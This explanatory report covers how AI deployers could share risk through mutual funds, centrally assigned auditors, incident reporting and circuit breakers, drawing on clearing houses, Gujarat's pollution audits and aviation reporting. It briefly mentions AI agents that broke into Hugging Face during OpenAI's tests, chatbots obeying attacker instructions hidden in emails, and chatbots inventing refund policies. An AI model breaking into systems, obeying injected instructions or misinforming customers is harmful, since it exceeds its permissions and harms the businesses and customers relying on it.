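The order in which the clearing house draws on these sources affects who has a reason to be careful. It uses the defaulter's money first. It then usually loses some of its own capital, which gives it a reason to set margins high enough. It uses the other members' contributions only after that.

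This worked well in 2008 for most of the contracts of Lehman Brothers, the failed investment bank. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, describes how the London clearing house dealt with Lehman's 66,390 interest-rate swaps. Closing them used about a third of the margin Lehman had deposited, and neither the clearing house nor its other members lost anything.

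### Nasdaq Clearing in September 2018

Ten years later, a private trader in Norway caused a larger problem with a much smaller portfolio. Einar Aas had bet through Nasdaq Clearing, in Stockholm, that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018, changes in the weather forecast and in German carbon policy pushed the prices apart.

Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) states that its margin for bets that lose money when the gap widens covered a widening of about €4. Since 2011 the gap had never changed by more than €1.60 in a day. That Monday it widened by €5.56. A trader who lost €1 million for every euro of widening would have lost €5.56 million with €4 million of margin, leaving the clearing house €1.56 million short.

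Aas could not meet Nasdaq's demand for more money, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning. It invited four members to bid for his contracts. The best bid left a loss that exceeded his collateral by €114 million.

| Source of money, in order of use | What it paid |
|---|---|
| Aas's own deposits | All of them |
| Nasdaq's first layer of capital | €7 million, all of it |
| Other members' contributions to the commodities default fund | €107 million of €166 million |
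| Nasdaq's second layer of capital, about €19 million | Nothing |
| A default fund shared with Nasdaq's other markets | Nothing |
| Further payments that members had guaranteed | Nothing |

The fund contained the default in that everyone on the other side of Aas's trades kept their contracts and the exchange stayed open. Members cleared an average of 6.3 terawatt-hours of Nordic power a day from 13 to 15 September, up from 5.4 earlier in the month.

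It also passed the loss to companies that had nothing to do with Aas. Nasdaq required each surviving member to pay in about 68.2% of its previous contribution, so one that had contributed €1 million owed another €682,000. Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that the members had until the following Monday to pay or face default themselves. All of them paid, but if the same price movement had left several members short of cash, the demand could have pushed some into default and left the others with a larger bill.

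Nasdaq was also lucky to have raised the fund to €166 million ten days before the default. In March the fund had held only €74 million, according to Reuters' *High stakes* (2018). If it had still been that size, €33 million of the loss would have remained after the first three sources were empty. Reuters wrote that the buffers could not have covered the loss, though Nasdaq's rules provided for three more layers. The loss would at least have used up Nasdaq's second layer of capital and reached the fund that its other markets shared.

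BIS blames the margins more than the size of the fund. Nasdaq had halved Aas's margin because it assumed German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. It charged him nothing extra for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market and would be hard to replace. BIS adds that competition between clearing houses may sometimes influence margins. If so, clearing houses would share the weakness that leads insurers to charge too little.

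Nasdaq bore about 6% of the €114 million and the members bore the rest, although they had not set the margin and could not inspect Aas's portfolio. In that respect they were more like New York's banks than Indiana's.

Nasdaq also did a poor job of checking whether its members could pay. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, fined it 300 million kronor (about €30 million). The regulator explained in *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) that the capital a member needed depended on its category and not on the size of its bets, and that Nasdaq checked members' finances only once a year, from their annual reports. A Stockholm court upheld the fine. The decision is good evidence of weak supervision, but it does not prove that better checks would have stopped Aas, who had met every margin call in the week before the default.

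Nasdaq responded by raising margins and putting in about €19 million more of its own money, to be used before the members' money. One member still said it was giving notice to leave because of the concentration of risk, according to *BIS slams Nasdaq Clearing for risk management failures*.

These arrangements alone could not handle a shock that hit many members at once. In September 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe, power prices rose so fast that financially sound Nordic electricity companies struggled to find cash for their margin calls. Sweden and Finland feared that one company's default would set off others, so they offered the companies about $33 billion in loans and guarantees. A default fund filled by the same companies could not have supplied that much money.

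### Which pools lasted

The shipping clubs and the mutual bank guarantees shared four features. Members bore a noticeable part of the losses they could have prevented, whether the member was a club that had admitted a bad ship or one of a few dozen banks. Someone who would have to pay for a member's failure could inspect and restrain that member beforehand. A member that lost its place in the pool also lost much of its business. When the regular contributions ran out, the pool could demand more from members that had not suffered the same loss.

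Clearing houses have the last two features and vary in the others. Nasdaq's default fund survived 2018 although its supervision was weak, because only one member failed and the rest could pay.

Outside money has mattered just as much for the largest losses. The clubs rely on reinsurers for over 90% of a claim like the *Dali*'s, and Nordic power companies turned to their governments in 2022. Indiana's banks managed without either, but they never had to pay for a failed member.

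These features are a reasonable starting point for designing a pool, but they come from a selected sample. The clubs are easy to study because they still exist, and only three states tried mutual bank guarantees. Some failed pools shared features with the successful ones. New York had three bank examiners, two of them chosen by the banks until 1837, but its fund ran out. Clearing houses with margins and guarantees failed in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. A fair test would require counting how many pools of each design failed, including small ones that left few records, and nobody appears to have compiled such a list across industries.

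## Shared auditing and who pays the auditor

In the pools that lasted, somebody could inspect members before they failed. Inspection helps only if inspectors report what they find, and that depends heavily on who hires them. Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please the company. Companies that deploy AI could instead pay for audits together and let a central body choose the auditors.

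### When a company hires its own auditor

Suppose a retailer needs a certificate for its refund chatbot. It pays an auditor $30,000 a year, and an honest audit costs the auditor $20,000 in staff time and testing, leaving a profit of $10,000. If the auditor reports that the chatbot invents refund policies, the retailer may hire a more lenient auditor next year. Falsely passing the chatbot would keep the client but could cost the auditor a licence worth $200,000. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected cost of losing the licence is only $4,000.

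A dishonest auditor can also charge less. An auditor who has already decided to pass the chatbot doesn't have to test it, and can sell the certificate for $10,000, a price at which an honest competitor would lose money.

In nearly every market, the audited company hires the auditor directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no exception. When Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly. Congress created a body to oversee auditors but left companies free to keep the ones they had.

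Penalties for lying may not be enough either. Max Bazerman and other researchers have suggested that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, even an auditor who means to be honest will tend to give the client the benefit of the doubt.

### Paying for audits from a common fund

Suppose 200 deployers each pay $28,000 a year into a fund, which raises $5.6 million. The arrangement could then work as follows:

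1. A central body keeps a list of qualified auditors and assigns one to each deployer at random. The deployer cannot refuse or dismiss its auditor.
2. The fund pays every auditor a fixed $22,000, enough to cover proper testing and a small profit. The 200 audits cost $4.4 million.
3. A second team repeats 40 of the audits without warning, which costs another $880,000.
4. The central body compares the two sets of results and drops auditors whose reports are consistently too favourable. It has $320,000 left to pay for this work.
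5. The reports go to somebody who can act on them, such as an insurer that can raise a premium or a mutual that can expel a member.

An auditor who falsified one report would have a 20% chance of facing a repeat audit, and an auditor who falsified ten would have an 89% chance of facing at least one.

The first three steps depend on one another. If the fund only raised the fee, auditors could keep the extra money without testing anything. If it only repeated some audits, companies would still look for lenient auditors. Random assignment would not stop an auditor from skipping the tests if the fee did not cover them.

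The central body also needs an incentive to seek accurate audits. A mutual that pays its members' claims has that incentive, because an audit that wrongly passes a member can cost it money. A trade association that mainly protects its industry's reputation may prefer favourable reports.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this kind of arrangement in Gujarat, an Indian state with many polluting factories. Since 1996 the state had required some of these factories to hire an auditor to visit three times a year and measure their air and water pollution. The auditor reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

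The scheme's written rules were sensible. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

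The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010 at all 473 eligible small and medium-sized plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
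| Fee | Negotiated, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew about | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In 2010, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Late in the second year, they also visited some plants under the old system so the researchers could see how honest those plants' auditors were.

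Auditors under the old system were often dishonest. The legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but the colleges found 59% above the limit. The auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. An invented reading just under the limit makes a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean.

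Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%. Some firms worked under both systems and reported more pollution at the plants where the central fund paid them, so better auditors do not explain the fall. But some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of plants just under the limit for particles and the colleges found 14% there.

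About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants.

The regulator's behaviour probably explains this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit. The heaviest polluters therefore had the most to fear from an honest audit.

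This is unusually strong evidence that the auditor's incentives matter, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. The evidence on emissions is somewhat weaker than the evidence on reporting, because it depends partly on a few plants under the old system that had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers considered the high readings genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

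The experiment also cannot show which part of the package worked. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began in 2010, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not assign the payments at random. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test whether companies would pay for such a system. They tentatively estimated the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

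Gujarat later adopted much of the package. In 2012 the regulator approved random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. This suggests that the system was practical to run. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the people who repeat the measurements might start to collude with the auditors.

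Repeating an AI audit would be harder than measuring the same chimney twice, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions and its provider may have updated the model in between. Both teams would have to record the model's version and ask enough questions to tell a false report from random variation. An auditor may also need months to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. New auditors would then have to learn the system less often, but the company would have more time to win the auditor over.

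### Membership without sanctions

Companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme adopted a shared standard, but nobody outside checked whether they met it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, started the programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls had found that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so each company's reputation depended on the others' behaviour.

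Every member of the association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but did not set results they had to achieve. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

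*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether members became cleaner. It used the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the US government from 1987 to 1996, weighted by how poisonous each substance was. For each branch of the industry and each year, King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions, so a large plant did not look dirty merely because it was large.

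Companies with worse scores were more likely to belong to the programme. Such adverse selection is likely if a badge is most useful to companies that need to reassure the public. Members reduced their emissions no faster than other companies after 1990, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly.

The finding that members did worse is uncertain. It loses statistical significance when each company is compared only with itself over time, although that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members did. It is safer to conclude that the programme gave its members no detectable advantage. Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully point to large improvements that the programme had not caused.

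King and Lenox contrast this with nuclear peer inspection, where a federal regulator backed the inspectors. They suggest that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who understand the business but do not compete in it. The industry moved in that direction. It replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had since replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

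A deployers' association could easily repeat the original mistake. It might require every member to have an AI policy, a responsible executive and an annual self-assessment, all of which a retailer could have without anyone testing its chatbot.

### One mistaken method behind many ratings

Honest auditors can still make mistakes, and if everyone relies on the same auditor, everyone will share its mistakes. Credit rating agencies had both problems before the 2008 financial crisis.

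The agencies graded mortgage securities, investments that pay out as homeowners repay their loans. The bank that created a security usually chose and paid the agency that rated it. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that handled the business of rating them. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the first agency appeared to have more business at stake.

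The agencies' methods also underestimated how often mortgages in different places would default together. Suppose an investment contains ten mortgage bonds, each with a 5% chance of default, and its safest part loses money only if at least four default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 0.1%. If the bonds all default or all survive, depending on whether house prices fall nationwide, the chance is 5%, nearly 50 times higher.

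The same assumption lay behind all the ratings, so an investor who bought securities from five different banks had spread the risk less than they might have believed. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its highest rating in 2006 later lost that rating. Banks and funds around the world relied on these ratings to decide what they could hold and how much capital they needed, so the downgrades hit them at about the same time.

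A common fund would have removed the agencies' reason to please the banks, but it would not have corrected the agencies' mistaken assumption. Gujarat's repeat checks had the same limitation. The engineering colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so they could catch an auditor who invented a reading but not a fault in the procedure.

For AI audits, the danger depends on how many different tests the auditors use. Suppose 1,000 deployers' systems share a hidden flaw, such as obeying instructions that an attacker has concealed in an email, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing it. If all the auditors use the same test, all 1,000 deployers have a 10% chance of receiving a false assurance together. If ten auditors each examine 100 deployers with separately designed tests, the chance that at least one auditor misses the flaw rises to 65%, but another auditor will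 very likely find it and can warn everyone.

A pool could therefore share findings and money while still testing in varied ways, and it could rotate the tests. If each test misses 10% of flaws, a flaw would have a 0.1% chance of surviving three annual audits with unrelated tests, compared with 10% if auditors repeated one test that missed the same flaws each time. The real benefit would be smaller, since auditors read the same research and may use similar language models to grade the answers.

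### Standards for companies that deploy AI

An auditor needs a standard to audit against. Trout and colleagues compare four that a deployer could use. They show the differences with the kind of error that cost Air Canada its case, an answer the system has invented:

| Standard | Who publishes it | What it requires about invented answers | Minimum test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | Does not mention them; companies define and document their own checks | No |
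| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Recommends safeguards and measurement | No, and no certificate |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body | Has a general requirement to check outputs | No |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, which also sells AI insurance | Requires specific safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with source documents | Yes |

AIUC-1 comes closest to measuring results, which Responsible Care failed to do. A company must pass third-party tests to receive the certificate. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, whereas ISO will probably revise its own about every five years. The disadvantage of such a detailed standard is that companies have to keep adjusting to new requirements. Trout and the other co-authors from AIUC disclose their interest in the standard and list its disadvantages. The remaining co-authors take no position on its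 merits.

Companies that want an ISO certificate hire the certifier themselves. If a deployer hires its AIUC-1 auditor the same way, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors had, however good the standard is. AIUC could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors and repeating some of their tests. It has the commercial power to do this because it already ties its insurance cover to the audit.

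The AIUC-1 certificate also has no requirements for the cloud or model providers behind a deployer, even though they are the most important source of correlated losses. It covers only how the company uses AI, so a thousand certified deployers could still depend on one model.

Few public rules require deployers to have such audits. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes one partial exception in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). American insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that sets expectations for governance, testing and monitoring of bias. It applies to insurers as deployers of AI, not to the companies they insure.

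### Licensed auditors

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit AI systems. Trout and colleagues describe versions of this proposal in which the organisation writes its own standard and companies volunteer for the audit. A developer or deployer whose product passes would gain a legal presumption that it had met its duty of care. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation that did its job badly.

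California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, had a similar design. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. A developer that failed certification would lose the protection but could still sell its product.

Such a scheme is weaker if a company can choose among several licensed bodies, because each body would then compete for clients through both lenient judgements and a lenient standard. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, could not change the legal limits. The threat of losing a licence would help only if the government could discover false passes, for example by repeating a sample of audits.

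AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would create a public register of auditors and set rules for their conduct. A register makes it easier to exclude dishonest auditors and to see who is qualified. But a register does not change who hires the auditors, and Gujarat's auditors were also on an official list.

### Audits of model developers

AVERI, a non-profit institute led by the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, promotes independent audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. It does research and advocacy but does not sell audits, so it has no audit clients to please. Four people from AVERI helped write the report by Trout and colleagues.

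In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the laboratory. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

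An embedded evaluator could see problems that a customer's auditor would miss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own tests, so an audit of deployed products would have come too late. But an evaluator who needs the laboratory's permission for access may hesitate to embarrass it. Shared funding, fixed terms and a right to report serious findings to a regulator would make that less likely. A laboratory that broke a voluntary promise would risk damage to its reputation, which was also the main sanction in Responsible Care.

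Audits of developers could do more to prevent shared failures than audits of deployers. If an evaluator noticed that a planned update made a model quicker to promise refunds, the developer could correct the update before it reached thousands of chatbots. Deployers would benefit even if they never saw the report, but they would need at least a summary of the findings to decide whether to switch models or add their own safeguards. An evaluator auditing the model would also learn little about the instructions a retailer gave it or the payments the retailer let it approve.

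### What insurance adds to an audit

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers can keep auditors honest because wrong audits cost insurers money. Suppose a policy covers a system with a 5% yearly chance of causing a $10 million loss. If an honest audit led to repairs that halved this chance, the insurer would save an average of $250,000 a year. It would therefore be willing to pay $22,000 for the audit and would gain nothing from a false pass.

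This reasoning applies only to losses the insurer would have to pay. If the policy excludes failures at model providers, as many AI policies do, the insurer saves nothing by having an auditor look for them. Harm that nobody can sue over does not affect its costs either.

The firm that arranges the audit may also not bear the loss if the system fails. AIUC designs and sells policies, but other insurers carry most of the risk. Suppose such a firm earns a 15% commission on a $600,000 premium. It gains $90,000 when a customer passes the audit and buys the policy, and another company pays if the system then fails. The insurers behind the policy can correct this by sharing profits and losses with the firm, or by checking some of the audits themselves. Without such terms, the link to insurance gives the firm another reason to want the customer to pass.

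Legal protection for certified companies can also weaken the insurer's interest in thorough audits, because it reduces claims without preventing harm. The insurer then has a reason to prefer a certificate that courts respect, regardless of how many faults the audit finds. Trout and colleagues warn that a law could lock in a poor standard that companies can easily game.

These problems get worse when the insurer also writes the standard. Insurers have some advantages in writing one, because they learn from claims and can change the requirements quickly. But an insurer could also weaken the standard to sell more policies, or use it to avoid paying claims. Trout and colleagues consider it an advantage for insurers that they can justify refusing a claim when a company hasn't followed a standard. If the requirements change every quarter, a deployer that missed one update could lose its cover over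 a safeguard unrelated to the accident. A policy could prevent this by letting the insurer refuse a claim only if the missing safeguard contributed to the loss.

CSIS raises a wider objection, that unelected private insurers would be setting public safety rules while needing to consider only their own losses. It answers that legislation on technology has often come too late or not at all. Fire safety offers a compromise between private rule-making and legislation. Insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still drafts model fire codes, but these have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them.

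The fire and electrical standards that insurers sponsored probably reduced harm. Trout and colleagues describe a safety switch that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. Underwriters Laboratories published a standard for it in 1996, and the national electrical code required the switch from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements in buildings and appliances may explain part of the fall.

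Underwriters Laboratories no longer depends on insurers for funding. With a similar separation for AI, insurers could contribute claims data and funding while an independent body wrote the standard and assigned the auditors. Insurers would still decide what to charge a company that failed an audit, but they would have less power over the criteria for failing.

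## Shared incident data and containing a failure

An audit tests a system as it was on one day. If the model provider changes the model a month later, the first sign of trouble may be a complaint to one of the companies that use it. That company can correct its own system, but other deployers will keep making the same mistake until they notice it or somebody warns them.

### From one complaint to a warning

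Suppose 300 retailers run refund chatbots on the same model, and each averages two complaints a week about invented refund policies. An update then raises the average to three. A single retailer can't tell at first, because even before the update it would get three or more complaints in about a third of weeks. It would need about 18 weeks of records to see the increase clearly.

If all 300 retailers report to one body, the weekly total rises from about 600 to about 900. That total would normally vary by only about 25 by chance, so the body could spot the change within a day or two. Even if the retailers reported only a tenth of their complaints, the rise would be clear within a week, as long as that fraction stayed the same.

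The fault would then go through five steps:

1. A retailer notices an invented refund. Software that compares each promised refund with the written policy would help.
2. The retailer reports what the chatbot promised, the estimated loss, and the model and version it was using.
3. The central body matches the reports. One retailer may have recorded a "billing dispute" and another a "chatbot error", so they need common categories. Investigators can also put the same questions to the model without the retailers' own instructions and documents. If it still invents refunds, the model is probably at fault. Comparing retailers that use other models would rule out a busy sales season.
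4. The body warns the provider and every deployer that uses the affected version.
5. The provider restores the old version. Until it does, retailers have an employee approve each refund.

If the fault costs each retailer $200 a day, a warning on the third day instead of the fifteenth saves the group $720,000.

### Reports from pilots

American aviation set up a system like this after a crash that a warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction while approaching Washington Dulles airport in cloud. They descended too early and hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, according to the magazine Aviation Safety, but the warning did not reach anyone outside the airline.

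The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked NASA to collect reports from the whole industry. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report any hazard or mistake, even if it caused no harm.

Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine pilots or suspend their licences over accidental violations that they report to NASA within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, violations that reveal a lack of competence, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and it can investigate if it learns of the event another way. But it cannot see who filed a report, and it says NASA has never breached that confidentiality.

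Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They combine reports of the same event and may call the reporter for details. They then remove the names and eventually destroy the original. If a report reveals a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it; NASA has no power to do so itself. In 2023, for example, the analysts warned the FAA that two of its charts disagreed about which way aircraft should circle near a radio beacon, and the FAA arranged a correction.

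By April 2026 the system had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", though it also credits the system with a large contribution to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. The corrected charts are good evidence that reports lead to repairs, but nobody can separate the system's effect on deaths from that of better aircraft and training.

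Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how common a danger is. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not increase 22-fold. An insurer could not set premiums from such numbers, but it could use the reports to find faults.

A deployers' pool could copy the FAA's promise by agreeing not to raise a member's premium over a near miss reported within ten days, but it could not guarantee that customers or regulators would be as lenient.

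### Claims against anaesthetists

American anaesthetists learned from accidents that had led to lawsuits. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers responded to a steep rise in malpractice premiums in the 1970s by setting up the Closed Claims Project. From the mid-1980s, doctors read insurers' files on claims that had ended and recorded what had gone wrong. The project kept the files confidential and published only combined results.

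In roughly the first 900 claims, the reviewers found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Most anaesthetists would never see such a case, and one who did might reasonably blame bad luck. With 14 files, the reviewers could look for common causes, such as sedation deep enough to hide a breathing problem.

Trout and colleagues report that insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. They also write that the project is widely regarded as a major cause of the fall in deaths from anaesthesia, from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The project probably helped, but the 1970s figure predates it. The society adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, when the project had barely started, and hospitals were buying better monitors at the same time.

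The share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32% over a similar period. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share would also fall if patients brought more claims for minor injuries. If 56 of 100 claims were severe, adding 75 minor claims would reduce the share to 32%.

Claims files include expert opinions and the amount paid, which makes them better evidence than voluntary reports. But Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set standards and prices, by which time a deployer may be using a different model. A pool for AI would therefore need reports of near misses as well as claims.

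### Data and alerts from cyber insurers

Cyber insurers kept their claims data to themselves for many years. In 2021 several large ones formed CyberAcuView, which combines its members' data and sends them the analysis. Policyholders benefit only if their insurers pass on what they learn.

Many cyber insurers scan their customers' systems, and they can also use these scans to warn customers about flaws. If researchers discover a flaw in a common email server, an insurer with 20,000 customers might find 300 that run it and tell them to install the fix, without waiting for any of them to be attacked or to report a problem.

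Trout and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that this kind of work reduces losses. The gap in loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) between the best-performing 25% of large cyber insurers and the worst-performing 25% grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware spread. But ranking insurers by their results guarantees a gap, and luck alone would widen it in a year of large losses. A German survey found that losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy, but insured businesses may have been more careful to begin with. Neither result separates the effect of alerts or shared data from that of better security requirements.

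### Incident reporting for AI in late 2026

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, open since 2020, groups news and other public reports about the same event, and the OECD's monitor gathers incidents from the news. These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but they rarely include the cost of an incident or the technical records needed to find its cause. A slightly worse refund chatbot would probably never appear in them. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with data from their customers. They also want a US government body to run a voluntary, anonymous database.

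The United States has no reporting body for ordinary AI failures. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) published a voluntary procedure for sharing information about AI security incidents. In July 2025 the Trump administration proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Similar centres already serve industries such as health care, but this would be the first for a technology. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a CISA official, said a draft plan was going through government and had no completion date, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By July 2026 Trout and colleagues thought the effort had stalled.

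IT-ISAC, an existing information-sharing centre for the technology industry, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that organisations like itself could share this information. It has an interest in that conclusion, but a new centre would take time to win its members' trust.

The government moved faster on a related problem, launching a clearinghouse in July 2026 for software flaws that AI models discover. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) quotes an official who said the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, would stop participants from wasting effort on the same flaws. Gold Eagle checks each reported flaw, removes duplicates and tells the software's makers through an existing disclosure system, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. The refund example has the same matching and warning steps, but Gold Eagle handles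 flaws that attackers could exploit, so it would have no reason to accept a report of an invented refund.

Responsibility within the US government is also unsettled. Geller reported in October that CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). In November, a US task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes (*AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026).

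Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any serious incident to a national authority, such as a death or serious damage to property. The provider normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and then the authority.

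An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Separately, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025.

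These duties will not create a shared database for deployers. Trout and colleagues note that much of the information will go only to the authorities, and a refund chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

### Mapping which deployers depend on which providers

A warning about a faulty model is most useful if it reaches everyone who uses that model, including companies that don't know they do. Suppose 120 members of a 300-member pool report using provider A. The other 180 bought finished chatbots and name only the seller. The pool asks the sellers and learns that 90 of those chatbots also run on provider A. The provider's failure would affect 210 members, or 70% of the pool, rather than the 40% that reported using it.

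Trout and colleagues want insurers to map these dependencies for AI, as they already do for cloud services. The map would include models, cloud services, and the outside tools and data sources that agents rely on. It would also record which companies' agents deal with one another and how much business passes between them, which could show where a cascade might spread.

Questionnaires would quickly go out of date, since a developer can change models in an afternoon. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers instead get usage data from model providers and cloud companies, including the model version each customer runs. This would be more accurate, but a provider sees only its own customers. If a software company buys access to a model and sells chatbots to 90 retailers, the provider may see only that company as a customer, so the pool would still need to ask the software company about the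 retailers.

### Circuit breakers

Sometimes a failure does most of its damage before anyone can send a warning, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. Limiting such a failure requires controls that work automatically.

A circuit breaker stops or restricts a system when its behaviour passes a set limit. A retailer could set its chatbot to hand refund requests to employees if it promises more than twice its usual daily amount in refunds. The retailer wouldn't need to know why the chatbot's behaviour had changed.

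A low limit catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. If each of 300 retailers has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, about three chatbots will stop needlessly every day. A breaker for the whole group could trip only when ten stop on the same day. If false alarms were independent, they would trip it about once in two and a half years. But a popular holiday sale might raise refunds everywhere and stop all the chatbots when retailers need them most.

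Trout and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would slow or isolate large groups of agents when they behave abnormally, much as stock exchanges halt trading. They also propose "agent firewalls" to block malicious instructions passing between different companies' agents. Both remain proposals, and most existing controls, such as limits on how many requests a customer can send, protect a single organisation from overload.

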